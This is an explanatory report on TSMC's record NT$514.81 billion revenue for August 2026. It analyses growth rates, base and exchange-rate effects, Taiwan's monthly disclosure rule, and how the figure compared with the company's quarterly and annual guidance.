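# TSMC's record monthly revenue in August 2026

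## TSMC and its monthly revenue reports

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, reported revenue of NT$514.81 billion for August 2026, a monthly record at the time. Its *August 2026 Revenue Report*, published on 10 September, shows that revenue rose 10.1% from July and 53.3% from August 2025. October revenue was higher still, at NT$586.89 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026). TSMC reports in New Taiwan dollars (NT$), which traded at about 32 to the US dollar in the third quarter of 2026.

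### The foundry business

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, for instance, designs and sells processors but has no factory to make them. It pays TSMC to print the circuits onto silicon wafers in TSMC's plants, called fabs. TSMC sells no chips under its own name. *TSMC’s August revenue jumps 53.3% as chip sales accelerate* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that it made products for 534 customers in 2025. *AI boom accelerates revenue growth at world's largest chipmaker TSMC* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's coverage of the August figure, lists Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Broadcom as the major customers.

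The process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, largely determines what these customers pay for. Nodes are named in nanometers (5nm, 3nm, 2nm), with smaller numbers for newer nodes. The names are labels and, as Nordqvist points out, don't give the exact size of every component on the chip. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less electricity for the same calculation.

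The other part of TSMC's work that matters for AI is advanced packaging, which joins several chips, such as a processor and its memory, into one closely connected unit. In TSMC's best-known version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor and stacks of fast memory sit side by side on a shared base, so data travels only millimeters between them.

An AI accelerator, a chip built to train or run AI models, needs a recent node because it does an enormous number of calculations at once, and it needs advanced packaging because it stalls if data reaches it too slowly. Few companies can supply both in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* links TSMC's position in late 2025 partly to CoWoS packaging and partly to demand for Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which TSMC makes on its N4 process. By the second quarter of 2026, AI processors had completely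 filled TSMC's 5/4nm and 3nm production lines, according to the Taipei research firm TrendForce in *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

A customer that wants to leave TSMC has two realistic alternatives, Samsung and Intel, and both were ahead of TSMC this year in the timing of their first 2nm products. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) counts one from each company in the first quarter, but did not expect TSMC's first until the third. Those products, Intel's Panther Lake and Samsung's Exynos 2600, are the companies' own processors for computers and phones, so they don't show that an outside designer of AI accelerators would trust either company to make its most valuable product. Such a designer would also have to rework the chip, because a layout drawn for one foundry's process does not fit another's. TSMC's 2nm process reached shops in the autumn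 in the A20 Pro chip in Apple's new iPhones, according to TrendForce News' *TSMC August Revenue Tops NT$500B for First Time* (2026). Chen's *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who said in October that TSMC had become more open about the bargaining power it gets from its technology and scale.

On 9 September, the day before TSMC released its August revenue, TrendForce published its foundry ranking for the second quarter. It put TSMC's share of the world market at 72.5%, a record according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TrendForce's figure a year earlier was 70.2%, according to LaPedus's *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*. TSMC's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was nearly US$40.2 billion. Samsung came second with US$3.26 billion and a 5.9% share, and the Chinese foundry SMIC came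 third with just over US$3 billion and 5.4%.

Design & Reuse's *Q2 Foundry Market Grows 29%... TSMC Dominates with 73% Share* (2026) reports that Counterpoint estimates the same quarter's shares at 73% for TSMC and 7% for Samsung. The two estimates differ by one point on Samsung and half a point on TSMC, so TSMC's large lead does not depend on one research firm's method. Both percentages are shares of revenue. TSMC's share of all wafers processed by foundries is almost certainly lower, because it does much of the industry's most expensive work.

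### Why the report comes every month

Most large companies outside Taiwan report their sales quarterly, Nvidia and Apple among them. TSMC publishes a figure every month because Taiwanese law obliges it to. The rule is in Article 36 of the Securities and Exchange Act, in the amended text that Taiwan's Presidential Office published in January 2012 under the title *證券交易法*. The article sets three deadlines for a company with publicly issued securities:

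- within three months of the end of the financial year, an annual report that an accountant has audited;
- within 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters, a financial report that an accountant has reviewed, which is a lighter check than an audit;
- by the 10th of each month, a statement of the previous month's operations, for which the article mentions no accountant at all.

The *List concerning what information Publicly-held companies should announce to the public* (2013), a table of filing duties under Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission, shows that companies have to report very little about their "operations" each month. Banks and insurers must file both revenue and expenses. An ordinary listed company that uses international accounting standards files its consolidated operating revenue and enters it in the Market Observation Post System, the public website for company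 filings. The list cites orders going back to August 1988 as the basis for the duty.

Companies may publish before the deadline on the 10th. TSMC released August's revenue on 10 September, but it released September's on 8 October, the date of Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026).

The monthly reports are meant to get accounting information to investors sooner, according to *Impact of Monthly Revenue Announcement to Investment Strategy* (Shen, 2015), a National Taiwan University master's thesis that describes the system as unique to Taiwan. A company must publish its July sales by 10 August, whereas the quarterly deadline alone would let it wait until the middle of November.

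Shen also tested whether investors use the figures. Earlier Taiwanese studies had mostly used small samples or lacked the actual announcement dates, and some found no significant effect. Shen collected 18,782 announcements by listed companies from 2013 and 2014, with their actual dates, and compared them with abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement not explained by the overall market. Better revenue news was associated with higher abnormal returns, and investors reacted more strongly to bad news than to good. The sample covers the whole Taiwanese market, and most of the companies are far smaller than TSMC, so the result is more useful as support for monthly reporting in general than as a prediction of how TSMC's own shares will move.

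### What the August release contains

The text of the release is two sentences of figures, followed by the names of the company's spokespeople. These reports also come with a short table, which in the July 2026 report has a single row, net revenue, and columns for the month, the comparison periods and the percentage changes.

Net revenue is sales minus items such as returns and discounts. Consolidated revenue combines the sales of TSMC and its subsidiaries, including the overseas factories, and excludes sales they make to each other. TSMC has reported only consolidated figures since January 2013, when it moved to Taiwan's version of the international accounting standards. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) gives the exact amount for August as NT$514,806 million.

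TSMC's revenue in August 2026 grew 10.1% month-on-month, from NT$467.58 billion in July. It grew 53.3% year-on-year, from the NT$335.77 billion given in TSMC's release for August 2025.

The last item is cumulative revenue for the year, which reached NT$3,386.87 billion from January through August 2026, 39.3% more than the NT$2,431.98 billion of the same months in 2025. This total is less affected than a single month's revenue by when particular batches of chips left the factory. August supplied a little over 15% of the total, compared with 12.5% if revenue had been spread evenly across the eight months.

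### What the release leaves out

The monthly reports include no profit figure, and readers can't calculate one because TSMC discloses its costs only with its quarterly accounts. Nordqvist reports that TSMC earned NT$706.56 billion in the second quarter on revenue of NT$1,270.38 billion. Record sales can coincide with thinner margins, for example while a new process is still expensive to run.

The release also doesn't break down revenue by customer, such as Nvidia or Apple, or by product, such as chips for data centers or phones, so it gives no figure for AI. *TSMC posts record monthly revenue for August on strong AI demand* (Chang and Kao, 2026) attributed the record to AI and new smartphones, citing analysts. That explanation is plausible, since TrendForce had reported full production lines and the first stocking-up for new iPhones. But it is an inference from other evidence, because the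 release doesn't explain the record.

Most of TSMC's revenue is the number of wafers it delivers multiplied by the price it charges for them, but the monthly release gives only total revenue. TrendForce found that both wafer shipments and average prices rose in the second quarter. Outsiders cannot tell from the August release whether TSMC shipped more wafers, raised its prices or sold a larger share of wafers made with its more expensive processes.

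The monthly figures are also unaudited, according to a note under TSMC's own table, but for 2026 this is apparently little cause for concern. Revenue for April, May and June adds up to NT$1,270.38 billion, exactly the amount in the second-quarter results. July, August and September add up to NT$1,494.24 billion, which matches the quarterly figure in the South Korean news article *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증* (황, 2026). The accountants who reviewed the quarterly accounts evidently required no changes to revenue, although a full audit comes only with the annual report.

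### Monthly revenue, quarterly results and guidance

TSMC's monthly reports give revenue only as a total, in NT$. Its quarterly results add profit, gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product), and breakdowns of sales by process node and by use. In the third quarter, according to 황, 3nm brought in 33% of wafer revenue, 5nm 28%, 7nm 10% and 2nm 8%. In the breakdown by use, AI accelerators fall under high-performance computing (HPC), which also includes other data-center and computer chips, so even the quarterly results do not report AI revenue separately.

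With its quarterly results, TSMC publishes guidance, which is its forecast for the next quarter. It forecasts revenue in US dollars. In July, TSMC's second-quarter release (2026) forecast third-quarter revenue of US$44.6 billion to US$45.8 billion, with margin forecasts that assumed an exchange rate of NT$32 to the US dollar.

For the third quarter of 2026 the sequence ran as follows.

| Date | Publication | Main content | Currency |
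|---|---|---|---|
| July | Second-quarter results | Profit, margins, breakdowns of sales | NT$ |
| July | Third-quarter guidance | Forecast range for revenue | US$ |
| By 10 August | July revenue | 467.58 billion | NT$ |
| 10 September | August revenue | 514.81 billion | NT$ |
| 8 October | September revenue | 511.86 billion | NT$ |
| 15 October | Third-quarter results | Profit, margins, breakdowns of sales | NT$ |
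| 15 October | Fourth-quarter guidance | Forecast range for revenue | US$ |

When TSMC published its August revenue, the forecast was two months old, September's revenue had yet to be reported, and the breakdowns were due five weeks later.

TSMC's monthly releases contain no dollar amounts, so news outlets convert the figures themselves, and they do not all use the same rate. Chang and Kao gave August revenue as US$16.32 billion, which implies a rate of about NT$31.5 to the dollar. EconoTimes gave October revenue as US$17.81 billion, which implies a rate of about NT$33. TSMC itself assumed NT$31.8 for the fourth quarter, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*. October revenue was 14% higher than August's in NT$, the currency TSMC reported, but only 9% higher in the outlets' dollar figures.

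## The August figure and its growth rates

TSMC set a monthly revenue record every month from May to August 2026. TrendForce News reported that August was the first month above NT$500 billion. Revenue fell 0.6% to NT$511.86 billion in September, then rose to NT$586.89 billion in October.

| Month of 2026 | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Month-on-month | Year-on-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 401.26 | +19.8% | +36.8% |
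| February | 317.66 | −20.8% | +22.2% |
| March | 415.19 | +30.7% | +45.2% |
| April | 410.73 | −1.1% | +17.5% |
| May | 416.98 | +1.5% | +30.1% |
| June | 442.68 | +6.2% | +67.9% |
| July | 467.58 | +5.6% | +44.7% |
| August | 514.81 | +10.1% | +53.3% |
| September | 511.86 | −0.6% | +54.6% |
| October | 586.89 | +14.7% | +59.7% |

The figures up to August are from TSMC's table for the year and its monthly releases. The September figures are from 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, and the October figures are from 黃's article of 10 November. The month-on-month rates for January and February are calculated from monthly revenue. January's rate uses December 2025 revenue of about NT$335.0 billion, which is the total of NT$1,046.09 billion in TSMC's fourth-quarter release (2026) minus the revenue of October and November.

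TSMC was growing so fast that it set monthly revenue records in seven of the first ten months of 2026, including January and March. Some of these records were very narrow, such as May's, which was only 0.4% above the previous high in March. August's revenue beat July's record by 10.1%, the widest margin of the year until October's revenue beat August's by 14%. TSMC first passed NT$400 billion in January and reached NT$500 billion seven months later.

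Focus Taiwan reported TSMC's "highest-ever sales for the month of September". This means sales were higher than in any earlier September, but they were still lower than in August 2026.

### Working out August's growth rates

August's revenue was NT$47.23 billion (10.1%) higher than July's NT$467.58 billion. It was NT$179.04 billion (53.3%) higher than the NT$335.77 billion reported for August 2025.

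The month-on-month rate shows the more recent change, but in 2026 it has ranged from −20.8% to +30.7%, so no single value is a guide to what comes next. Revenue that grew by 10.1% every month, for example, would more than triple in a year. The year-on-year rate compares a month with the same month a year earlier, which removes most seasonal patterns, such as the stocking-up before Apple's autumn phone launches. However, it depends on only two months, and either could be unusual.

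The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In September 2026, revenue fell from the month before, but year-on-year growth rose from 53.3% to 54.6% because revenue had fallen by more in September 2025, by 1.4% according to TSMC's release for that month.

TSMC's August revenue roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026. The company reported a year-over-year increase of 33.8% for August 2025, which puts August 2024 revenue at about NT$251 billion. Compounded with the 53.3% increase for August 2026, that makes a two-year rise of 105%, or an average of about 43% a year.

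Revenue nearly doubled across the whole third quarter, not just in August. It rose 97%, from NT$759.69 billion in 2024, according to TSMC's third-quarter release (2024), to NT$1,494.24 billion in 2026.

### Base effects

A growth rate can be high or low because the earlier period was unusual, which is known as a base effect. For example, TSMC's revenue in June 2026 was only 7.8% higher than in April, but year-on-year growth was 17.5% in April and 67.9% in June.

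Most of the gap came from the 2025 revenue used as the base. Dividing each month's 2026 revenue by one plus its growth rate gives about NT$349.6 billion for April 2025, a strong month, and NT$263.7 billion for June 2025, a weak month about 25% lower. Compared with April 2025 revenue, June 2026 revenue would have shown growth of about 27%.

Longer periods reduce the problem because strong and weak months in the base partly offset each other. Growth for the second quarter was about 36%, between the two extremes. Cumulative year-over-year growth also moved less, from 29.9% for January through April, according to TSMC's April 2026 release, to 35.6% for January through June, according to its June 2026 release.

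August 2025 was an ordinary month, so there is little reason to suspect that a weak base inflated August 2026's 53.3% year-over-year growth. Revenue was about NT$323 billion in July 2025, NT$335.77 billion in August and NT$330.98 billion in September. It rose to NT$367.47 billion in October, then fell back close to its earlier level, at NT$343.61 billion in November and about NT$335.0 billion in December.

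The growth rate depends little on the choice of August 2025 as the base month. August 2026 revenue was 56% above the monthly average for the third quarter of 2025 and 52% above the monthly average for the second half of that year. August 2025 revenue had also been well above that of August 2024, so TSMC was not recovering from a slump.

The later months of 2026 support the same conclusion. Year-over-year revenue growth was faster in October than in August or September, even though October 2025 was TSMC's best month of that year.

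August 2025 was unusual in one respect, though, and that was the exchange rate.

### Growth in US dollars

TSMC's customers pay mostly in US dollars, but TSMC reports its revenue in NT$, so a weaker NT$ raises reported revenue even when sales in dollars stay the same. US$1 billion in sales was worth about NT$29.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about NT$32.0 billion a year later, an increase of 7%.

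TSMC publishes revenue for the whole third quarter in both currencies, which shows the size of the effect. Revenue rose 50.9% in NT$ and 41.2% in US dollars. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, attributes the difference to currency movements, and the average exchange rates support this. The table gives these rates for three years, calculated by dividing the quarter's NT$ revenue by its dollar revenue.

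| Third quarter | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Year-on-year | Revenue (US$ billion) | Year-on-year | NT$ per US$ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 759.69 | +39.0% | 23.50 | +36.0% | 32.3 |
| 2025 | 989.92 | +30.3% | 33.10 | +40.8% | 29.9 |
| 2026 | 1,494.24 | +50.9% | 46.72 | +41.2% | 32.0 |

The calculated rate for 2025 agrees with the average of 29.91 in TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). The report's averages for all of 2025 and 2024 are higher, at 31.11 and 32.13, so the NT$ was unusually strong in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, each dollar brought in about 6.9% more NT$. Compounding that 6.9% with the 41.2% growth in dollars gives the 50.9% growth that TSMC reported in NT$.

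The table also shows that third-quarter growth barely changed in US dollars, from 40.8% in 2025 to 41.2% in 2026, although it rose from 30.3% to 50.9% in NT$. The strong NT$ in 2025 reduced that year's reported growth and, by lowering the base for comparison, increased the 2026 figure. Nearly all of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the exchange rate. Steady percentage growth still added more revenue each year, with TSMC's third-quarter revenue rising by US$9.6 billion in 2025 and US$13.6 billion in 2026.

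Exchange rates had almost no effect on growth over two years, because the exchange rate in the third quarter of 2026 was close to its 2024 level. Quarterly revenue rose 97% in NT$ and 99% in US dollars over that period.

TSMC reports monthly revenue only in NT$, so August's growth in US dollars has to be estimated. If the exchange rate in each August equaled the average for its quarter, revenue rose about 43%, from about US$11.2 billion in August 2025 to about US$16.1 billion in August 2026. This estimate, calculated from TSMC's figures, could be off by a few points because the rate moves within a quarter. At the rate of about NT$31.5 per US dollar that news outlets used in September 2026, for example, growth would be 45%. Either way, August's growth in US dollars was well below the 53.3% growth in NT$ but slightly faster than growth for the quarter as a whole.

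The US dollar growth rate is the better measure of demand because it is closer to what customers spent. The NT$ growth rate matters more for TSMC's profit because the company pays many of its costs, including its Taiwanese staff's wages, in NT$.

The exchange rate affected comparisons within 2026 much less. It averaged 31.59 in the first quarter, according to TSMC's first-quarter financial statements (2026), about 31.6 in the second and about 32.0 in the third. 黃 reports that third-quarter revenue rose 17.6% from the second quarter in NT$ and 16.2% in dollars. Currency is therefore unlikely to explain much of August's 10.1% rise from July.

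October's growth looks faster than August's 43% to 45% in US dollars too. The exchange rate averaged NT$31.01 to the dollar in the fourth quarter of 2025, so the base for October was less distorted than the base for August. If the rate in October 2026 was 31.8, as TSMC assumed for the quarter, revenue grew by about 56% in dollars. At the rate of nearly 33 implied by press reports in November, it grew by about 50%.

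### Dollar amounts in news reports

The news outlets' dollar conversions differ slightly. Baystreet.ca's *Taiwan Semiconductor’s August Revenue Rose 53% To Record High* put August revenue at US$16.35 billion, while Chang and Kao put it at US$16.32 billion. For October, EconoTimes' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. Reports 59.7% October Revenue Gain* (2026) cites CNBC's figure of US$17.88 billion, while the other EconoTimes article gives US$17.81 billion.

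In both cases the outlets agreed on the NT$ amount but most likely converted it at the current market rate, which changes from hour to hour. The two values for August imply rates of 31.55 and 31.49, a difference of 0.2%. A rate from 10 September is also not quite right for sales made throughout August. At the third quarter's average rate, August revenue would be about US$16.1 billion, a little below both published values.

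A missing "NT" can cause a far bigger error. Baystreet.ca printed the figure as "$514.8 billion New Taiwan dollars", which omits "NT" but still names the currency. The page's short description, the kind search engines display, cuts off right after "$514.8 billion". Anyone who took that for US dollars would overstate TSMC's sales by a factor of about 32. The mistake is easy to catch because TSMC's revenue for the entire third quarter was US$46.72 billion.

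### Revenue per day

TSMC's factories run day and night, so they have more time to produce in a longer month. July and August both have 31 days, so the 10.1% rise between them did not come from extra production days. September has one day fewer, which affects its comparison with August.

Revenue averaged NT$16.6 billion per calendar day in August and NT$17.1 billion in September. September's daily average was about 3% higher than August's, although its monthly total was 0.6% lower. In October, which has 31 days, the daily average was NT$18.9 billion, 11% above September's, while the monthly total rose 14.7%.

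The same adjustment changes several other months in the series:

- February's fall from January shrinks from 20.8% to about 12%, since February had three fewer days.
- April's revenue was 1.1% below March's in total but about 2% above it per day.
- May set a record in total, yet its revenue per day was nearly 2% below April's.

This is only a rough check, because revenue does not accumulate evenly through the month. TSMC books a sale when the goods pass to the customer, so a large batch that leaves on 1 September counts toward September even if TSMC made nearly all of it in August.

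Small shifts of this kind could easily have changed which month ranked higher. August's total was NT$2.95 billion higher than September's, a little over four hours of revenue at August's pace. September had higher revenue per day, but the two months would have been level on that measure if customers had received about NT$7 billion of September's goods, less than half a day's worth, before the end of August. The figures are good evidence that sales held steady from August to September, but they don't show which month was stronger.

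August's rise from July is harder to explain by timing. The two months' revenue would have been equal if about NT$24 billion of goods, or a day and a half of revenue, had reached customers in July instead of August. Even if that much was delayed until August, the delay was not the main reason for August's high revenue, because September's revenue was 9.5% above July's and October's was higher still.

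## How August compared with the company's forecasts

On 16 July 2026, TSMC forecast third-quarter revenue of US$44.6 billion to US$45.8 billion. The midpoint, US$45.2 billion, was 12% above second-quarter revenue and 37% above revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Even the bottom of the range was above the US$42.6 billion that analysts had expected, according to Newsquawk's *TSMC (TSM/2330 TT) Q3 guidance (USD)* (2026).

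At TSMC's assumed rate of NT$32 to the dollar, the forecast range is NT$1,427 billion to NT$1,466 billion, which can be compared with monthly revenue. This conversion is not part of the forecast, since TSMC's July release applied the assumed rate only to its margin forecasts.

### What TSMC still needed after August

July's revenue of NT$467.58 billion was a record, but it was slightly less than a third of the low end of TSMC's quarterly forecast. Analysts cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's July sales hit record high* (2026) said the company had to average NT$480 billion to NT$499 billion in August and September to meet the forecast. Any average in that range would have exceeded July's record.

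TSMC's August revenue of NT$514.81 billion was well above the monthly average it needed to meet its third-quarter forecast. Revenue for July and August totaled NT$982.39 billion, so TSMC could reach the forecast with NT$445 billion to NT$483 billion in September.

| NT$ billion, at NT$32 per US$ | After July | After August |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue so far | 467.58 | 982.39 |
| Still needed for the bottom of the range | 959.62 | 444.81 |
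| Still needed for the top of the range | 998.02 | 483.21 |
| Needed per remaining month | 480–499 | 445–483 |
| Compared with the latest month | 3% to 7% higher | 6% to 14% lower |

On 10 September, Chang and Kao cited analysts who thought TSMC was on track to "meet and possibly exceed" its guidance. If September's revenue had equaled July's, the quarter's revenue would have been NT$1,450 billion, just above the midpoint of the guidance. If it had equaled August's, the total would have been NT$1,497 billion, 2% above the top of the range.

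In the 16 months from May 2025 to August 2026, TSMC's revenue fell by more than 6% from the previous month four times, in May, June and November 2025 and in February 2026. The falls in June and February were larger than 14%. Going by that record, TSMC had about a one in eight chance of missing the bottom of the range and a one in four chance of failing to beat the top. Sixteen months is a small sample, but it suggests that "possibly exceed" was cautious wording.

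September is a day shorter than August, so TSMC had slightly less margin for error than the monthly totals suggest. It could meet its forecast with daily revenue 3% to 11% below August's.

August's growth rate is harder to compare with the forecast because the 53.3% rise from August 2025 was in NT$, while the 37% growth at the midpoint of the guidance was in US dollars. At each year's average third-quarter exchange rate, combined revenue for July and August grew about 39% in US dollars. That was slightly faster than the 38% growth at the top of the guidance range, but the gap was much smaller than the one between 53% and 37%.

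### Why the exchange rate mattered

Nobody outside TSMC could finish this calculation in September because it depended on the quarter's average exchange rate. Each NT$1 change in that rate moves the converted range by about NT$45 billion, which is more than the range's full width of NT$38 billion.

The table gives the range at four possible rates. Its last column converts the revenue TSMC eventually reported, NT$1,494.24 billion, at the same rates.

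| Average NT$ per US$ | Guidance in NT$ billion | Needed in September (NT$ billion) | Actual NT$ total in US$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5 | 1,405–1,443 | 423–460 | 47.4 |
| 32.0 | 1,427–1,466 | 445–483 | 46.7 |
| 32.5 | 1,450–1,489 | 467–506 | 46.0 |
| 33.0 | 1,472–1,511 | 489–529 | 45.3 |

The total of NT$1,494.24 billion would have fallen inside the guidance range only if the average exchange rate had been weaker than about NT$32.6 to the US dollar. At NT$33, it would have been close to the midpoint.

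There was little sign of such a weak NT$ on 10 September. News outlets were converting August's revenue at about NT$31.5 to the US dollar, a stronger rate than TSMC had assumed, so TSMC needed even less revenue in September. The analysts' conclusion was therefore fairly safe, although the NT$ figures alone could not prove it.

The same comparison was misleading a year earlier. For the third quarter of 2025, TSMC had forecast revenue of US$31.8 billion to US$33.0 billion and assumed an exchange rate of NT$29 to the US dollar, which put the top of the range at NT$957 billion. Actual revenue was NT$989.92 billion, 3.4% higher. Most of that difference came from the exchange rate, which averaged NT$29.91. In US dollars, revenue was $33.10 billion, only 0.3% above the top of the range, and TSMC (2025) described it as "slightly ahead" of guidance.

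Focus Taiwan (2025) also attributed the difference to currency, but mistakenly credited "a stronger Taiwan dollar". The NT$ was weaker than TSMC had assumed.

### The third-quarter result

On 15 October, TSMC reported third-quarter revenue of US$46.72 billion, 2.0% above the top of its forecast range and 3.4% above the midpoint. Revenue in dollars rose 16.2% from the previous quarter, compared with the 12% rise TSMC had forecast at the midpoint.

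Currency does not explain why revenue beat the forecast this time. The exchange rate averaged NT$31.98 to the US dollar, almost exactly the 32 that TSMC had assumed. At 32, revenue would have been US$46.70 billion, a difference of about US$25 million. TSMC beat the top of its range by US$920 million.

July's revenue was slightly behind the pace the forecast required. The revenue above the forecast came in August and September, which averaged NT$513 billion. August's report was therefore the first monthly figure to suggest that TSMC would beat its guidance, and it indicated the margin fairly well. A reader who assumed that September would match August, and who used TSMC's exchange rate of NT$32 to the US dollar, would have predicted quarterly revenue of US$46.8 billion.

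Nordqvist quotes TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, attributing the result to strong demand for the company's newest processes. Huang had given the same reason in July for expecting growth, so it does not explain why revenue was higher than forecast.

### TSMC's record against its guidance

From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue was above its forecast range in four quarters and at the top of the range in one.

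| Quarter | Guidance (US$ billion) | Result (US$ billion) | Above midpoint | Compared with top | Assumed NT$ per US$ | Average NT$ per US$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 31.8–33.0 | 33.10 | 2.2% | 0.3% above | 29.0 | 29.91 |
| Q4 2025 | 32.2–33.4 | 33.73 | 2.8% | 1.0% above | 30.6 | 31.01 |
| Q1 2026 | 34.6–35.8 | 35.90 | 2.0% | 0.3% above | 31.6 | 31.59 |
| Q2 2026 | 39.0–40.2 | 40.20 | 1.5% | Equal | 31.7 | 31.60 |
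| Q3 2026 | 44.6–45.8 | 46.72 | 3.4% | 2.0% above | 32.0 | 31.98 |

The range for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from TSMC's third-quarter release (2025), and the result is calculated from NT$ revenue and the average exchange rate in its *Quarterly Management Report*. The first-quarter figures come from TSMC's guidance table (2026), and the second-quarter range comes from its first-quarter release (2026).

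If the midpoint were TSMC's best estimate, with results equally likely to fall above or below it, the chance of five results in a row above it would be 1 in 32. The midpoint is therefore probably lower than what TSMC actually expects. The company has good reason to be careful, since investors tend to punish a missed forecast more than they reward a narrow beat.

The five quarters all fall within the same AI boom, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence that TSMC forecasts cautiously. If demand kept growing faster than anyone expected, even an unbiased forecaster would have been too low each time.

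Still, caution probably explains much of the gap between TSMC's forecasts and its results. A wafer takes months to process, and TSMC plans production with its customers well in advance, so when it issued its forecast in mid-July, it must have known most of what it would deliver by the end of September. Its results have also consistently been between 1.5% and 3.4% above the midpoint of the forecast range, as you would expect from a company with good information and a small safety margin.

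Reaching the top of the forecast range is close to normal for TSMC. In the four quarters before the third quarter of 2026, revenue was on average 2.1% above the midpoint. Adding 2.1% to July's midpoint gives US$46.2 billion, which is above the top of the range. Actual revenue was about US$0.5 billion higher than that, and this smaller gap is a better measure of how much the quarter exceeded expectations based on TSMC's record.

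### The full-year forecast

TSMC also forecasts its full-year revenue growth in US dollars and has raised its 2026 forecast three times. The amounts in the table are calculated from 2025 revenue of about US$122.4 billion.

| Month of 2026 | Forecast growth for the year | Implied revenue (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| January | Close to 30% | About 159 |
| April | More than 30% | More than 159 |
| July | Slightly above 40% | More than 171 |
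| October | About 44% | About 176 |

TSMC's forecast for the year has been much less accurate than its quarterly ones. If revenue grows 44%, it will exceed the January forecast by about US$17 billion, or more than 10%. Errors are naturally larger over a longer period, and in January TSMC could not have had firm orders for everything it would make in December.

On 10 September, TSMC was well ahead of its forecast for the quarter but only about level with its forecast for the year. Revenue for January through August was up 39.3% in NT$, but only about 38% in US dollars. To reach even 40% growth for the year, TSMC needed revenue in the last four months to grow by about 44% in US dollars. August's growth, at about 43%, was roughly at that pace.

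TSMC raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to about 44% on 15 October, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports. The new forecast can mostly be worked out from the quarterly figures TSMC announced the same day. Revenue for the first three quarters was US$122.8 billion, slightly more than in all of 2025. Adding the US$53.3 billion midpoint of the fourth-quarter guidance gives US$176.1 billion, 43.8% more than in 2025. The bottom and top of the guidance range would give growth of 43.0% and 44.7%.

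Part of the increase in the forecast since July was revenue that TSMC had already earned. If "slightly above 40%" meant 41%, for example, the October revision added about US$3.5 billion. About US$1.5 billion of that came from third-quarter revenue exceeding the midpoint of the company's forecast. The other US$2 billion came from a stronger outlook for the fourth quarter, for which July's forecasts had implied revenue of about US$51 billion.

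### The fourth quarter so far

TSMC forecast revenue of US$52.3 billion to US$54.3 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026. The midpoint is 14% above third-quarter revenue and 58% above revenue a year earlier, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call. At TSMC's assumed exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar, the range is NT$1,663 billion to NT$1,727 billion.

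The range spans US$2.0 billion, wider than TSMC's previous five, which each spanned US$1.2 billion. Its width is 3.8% of the midpoint, up from 2.7% in the third quarter and about the same as a year earlier. Revenue now has to be more than 1.9% above the midpoint to beat the top of the range, compared with 1.3% in the third quarter. Four of the last five results beat their midpoints by more than 1.9%. If revenue beat the midpoint by the average amount, 2.4%, it would be about US$54.6 billion.

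October's revenue of NT$586.89 billion was 34.6% of the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast at the assumed exchange rate, slightly more than a third. TSMC needs to average about NT$570 billion in November and December to reach the top of the range, as 黃 calculates, and about NT$538 billion to reach the bottom. It can stay within its forecast with monthly revenue 3% to 8% below October's, whereas after July it had needed August and September to average 3% to 7% above July's. Even an average of NT$538 billion would be more than August's record.

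TSMC may not beat its forecast again, despite October's strong revenue. In 2025, monthly revenue fell after October, and fourth-quarter revenue was 2.85 times October's. The same ratio in 2026 would put fourth-quarter revenue at NT$1,671 billion, or about US$52.5 billion at the assumed exchange rate, close to the bottom of the forecast range. TSMC also issued its forecast halfway through October and presumably took the strong month into account.

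The exchange rate is a larger risk to the comparison than it was in September. News outlets converted October's revenue at nearly NT$33 to the dollar when TSMC reported it in November. If the rate averaged 33 for the quarter, the forecast range would be NT$1,726 billion to NT$1,792 billion, and TSMC would need NT$570 billion to NT$603 billion in each of the last two months of the quarter. The dollar forecast would be no harder to meet, because a weaker NT$ would also raise reported monthly revenue. But monthly figures that seemed near the top of the range at NT$31.8 to the dollar would actually be near the bottom.

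TSMC has until 10 December to publish its November revenue, and it had not done so by 5 December.

### What TSMC said about 2027

TSMC gave no growth forecast for 2027 in its prepared remarks in October. Chief executive C.C. Wei said that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were affecting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets, and that TSMC was therefore planning prudently for 2027. *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看* (黃, 2026) lists memory chips among the components that have become more expensive. A phone maker that pays more for memory may have to raise its prices, and would then sell fewer phones and need fewer processors from TSMC.

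These remarks are weak evidence that TSMC expects a slowdown. Wei gave almost the same warning in July, on the call where TSMC raised its 2026 growth forecast from more than 30% to slightly above 40%, and revenue then exceeded the top of the quarterly forecast range. The only notable change in October was that he applied the warning specifically to 2027.

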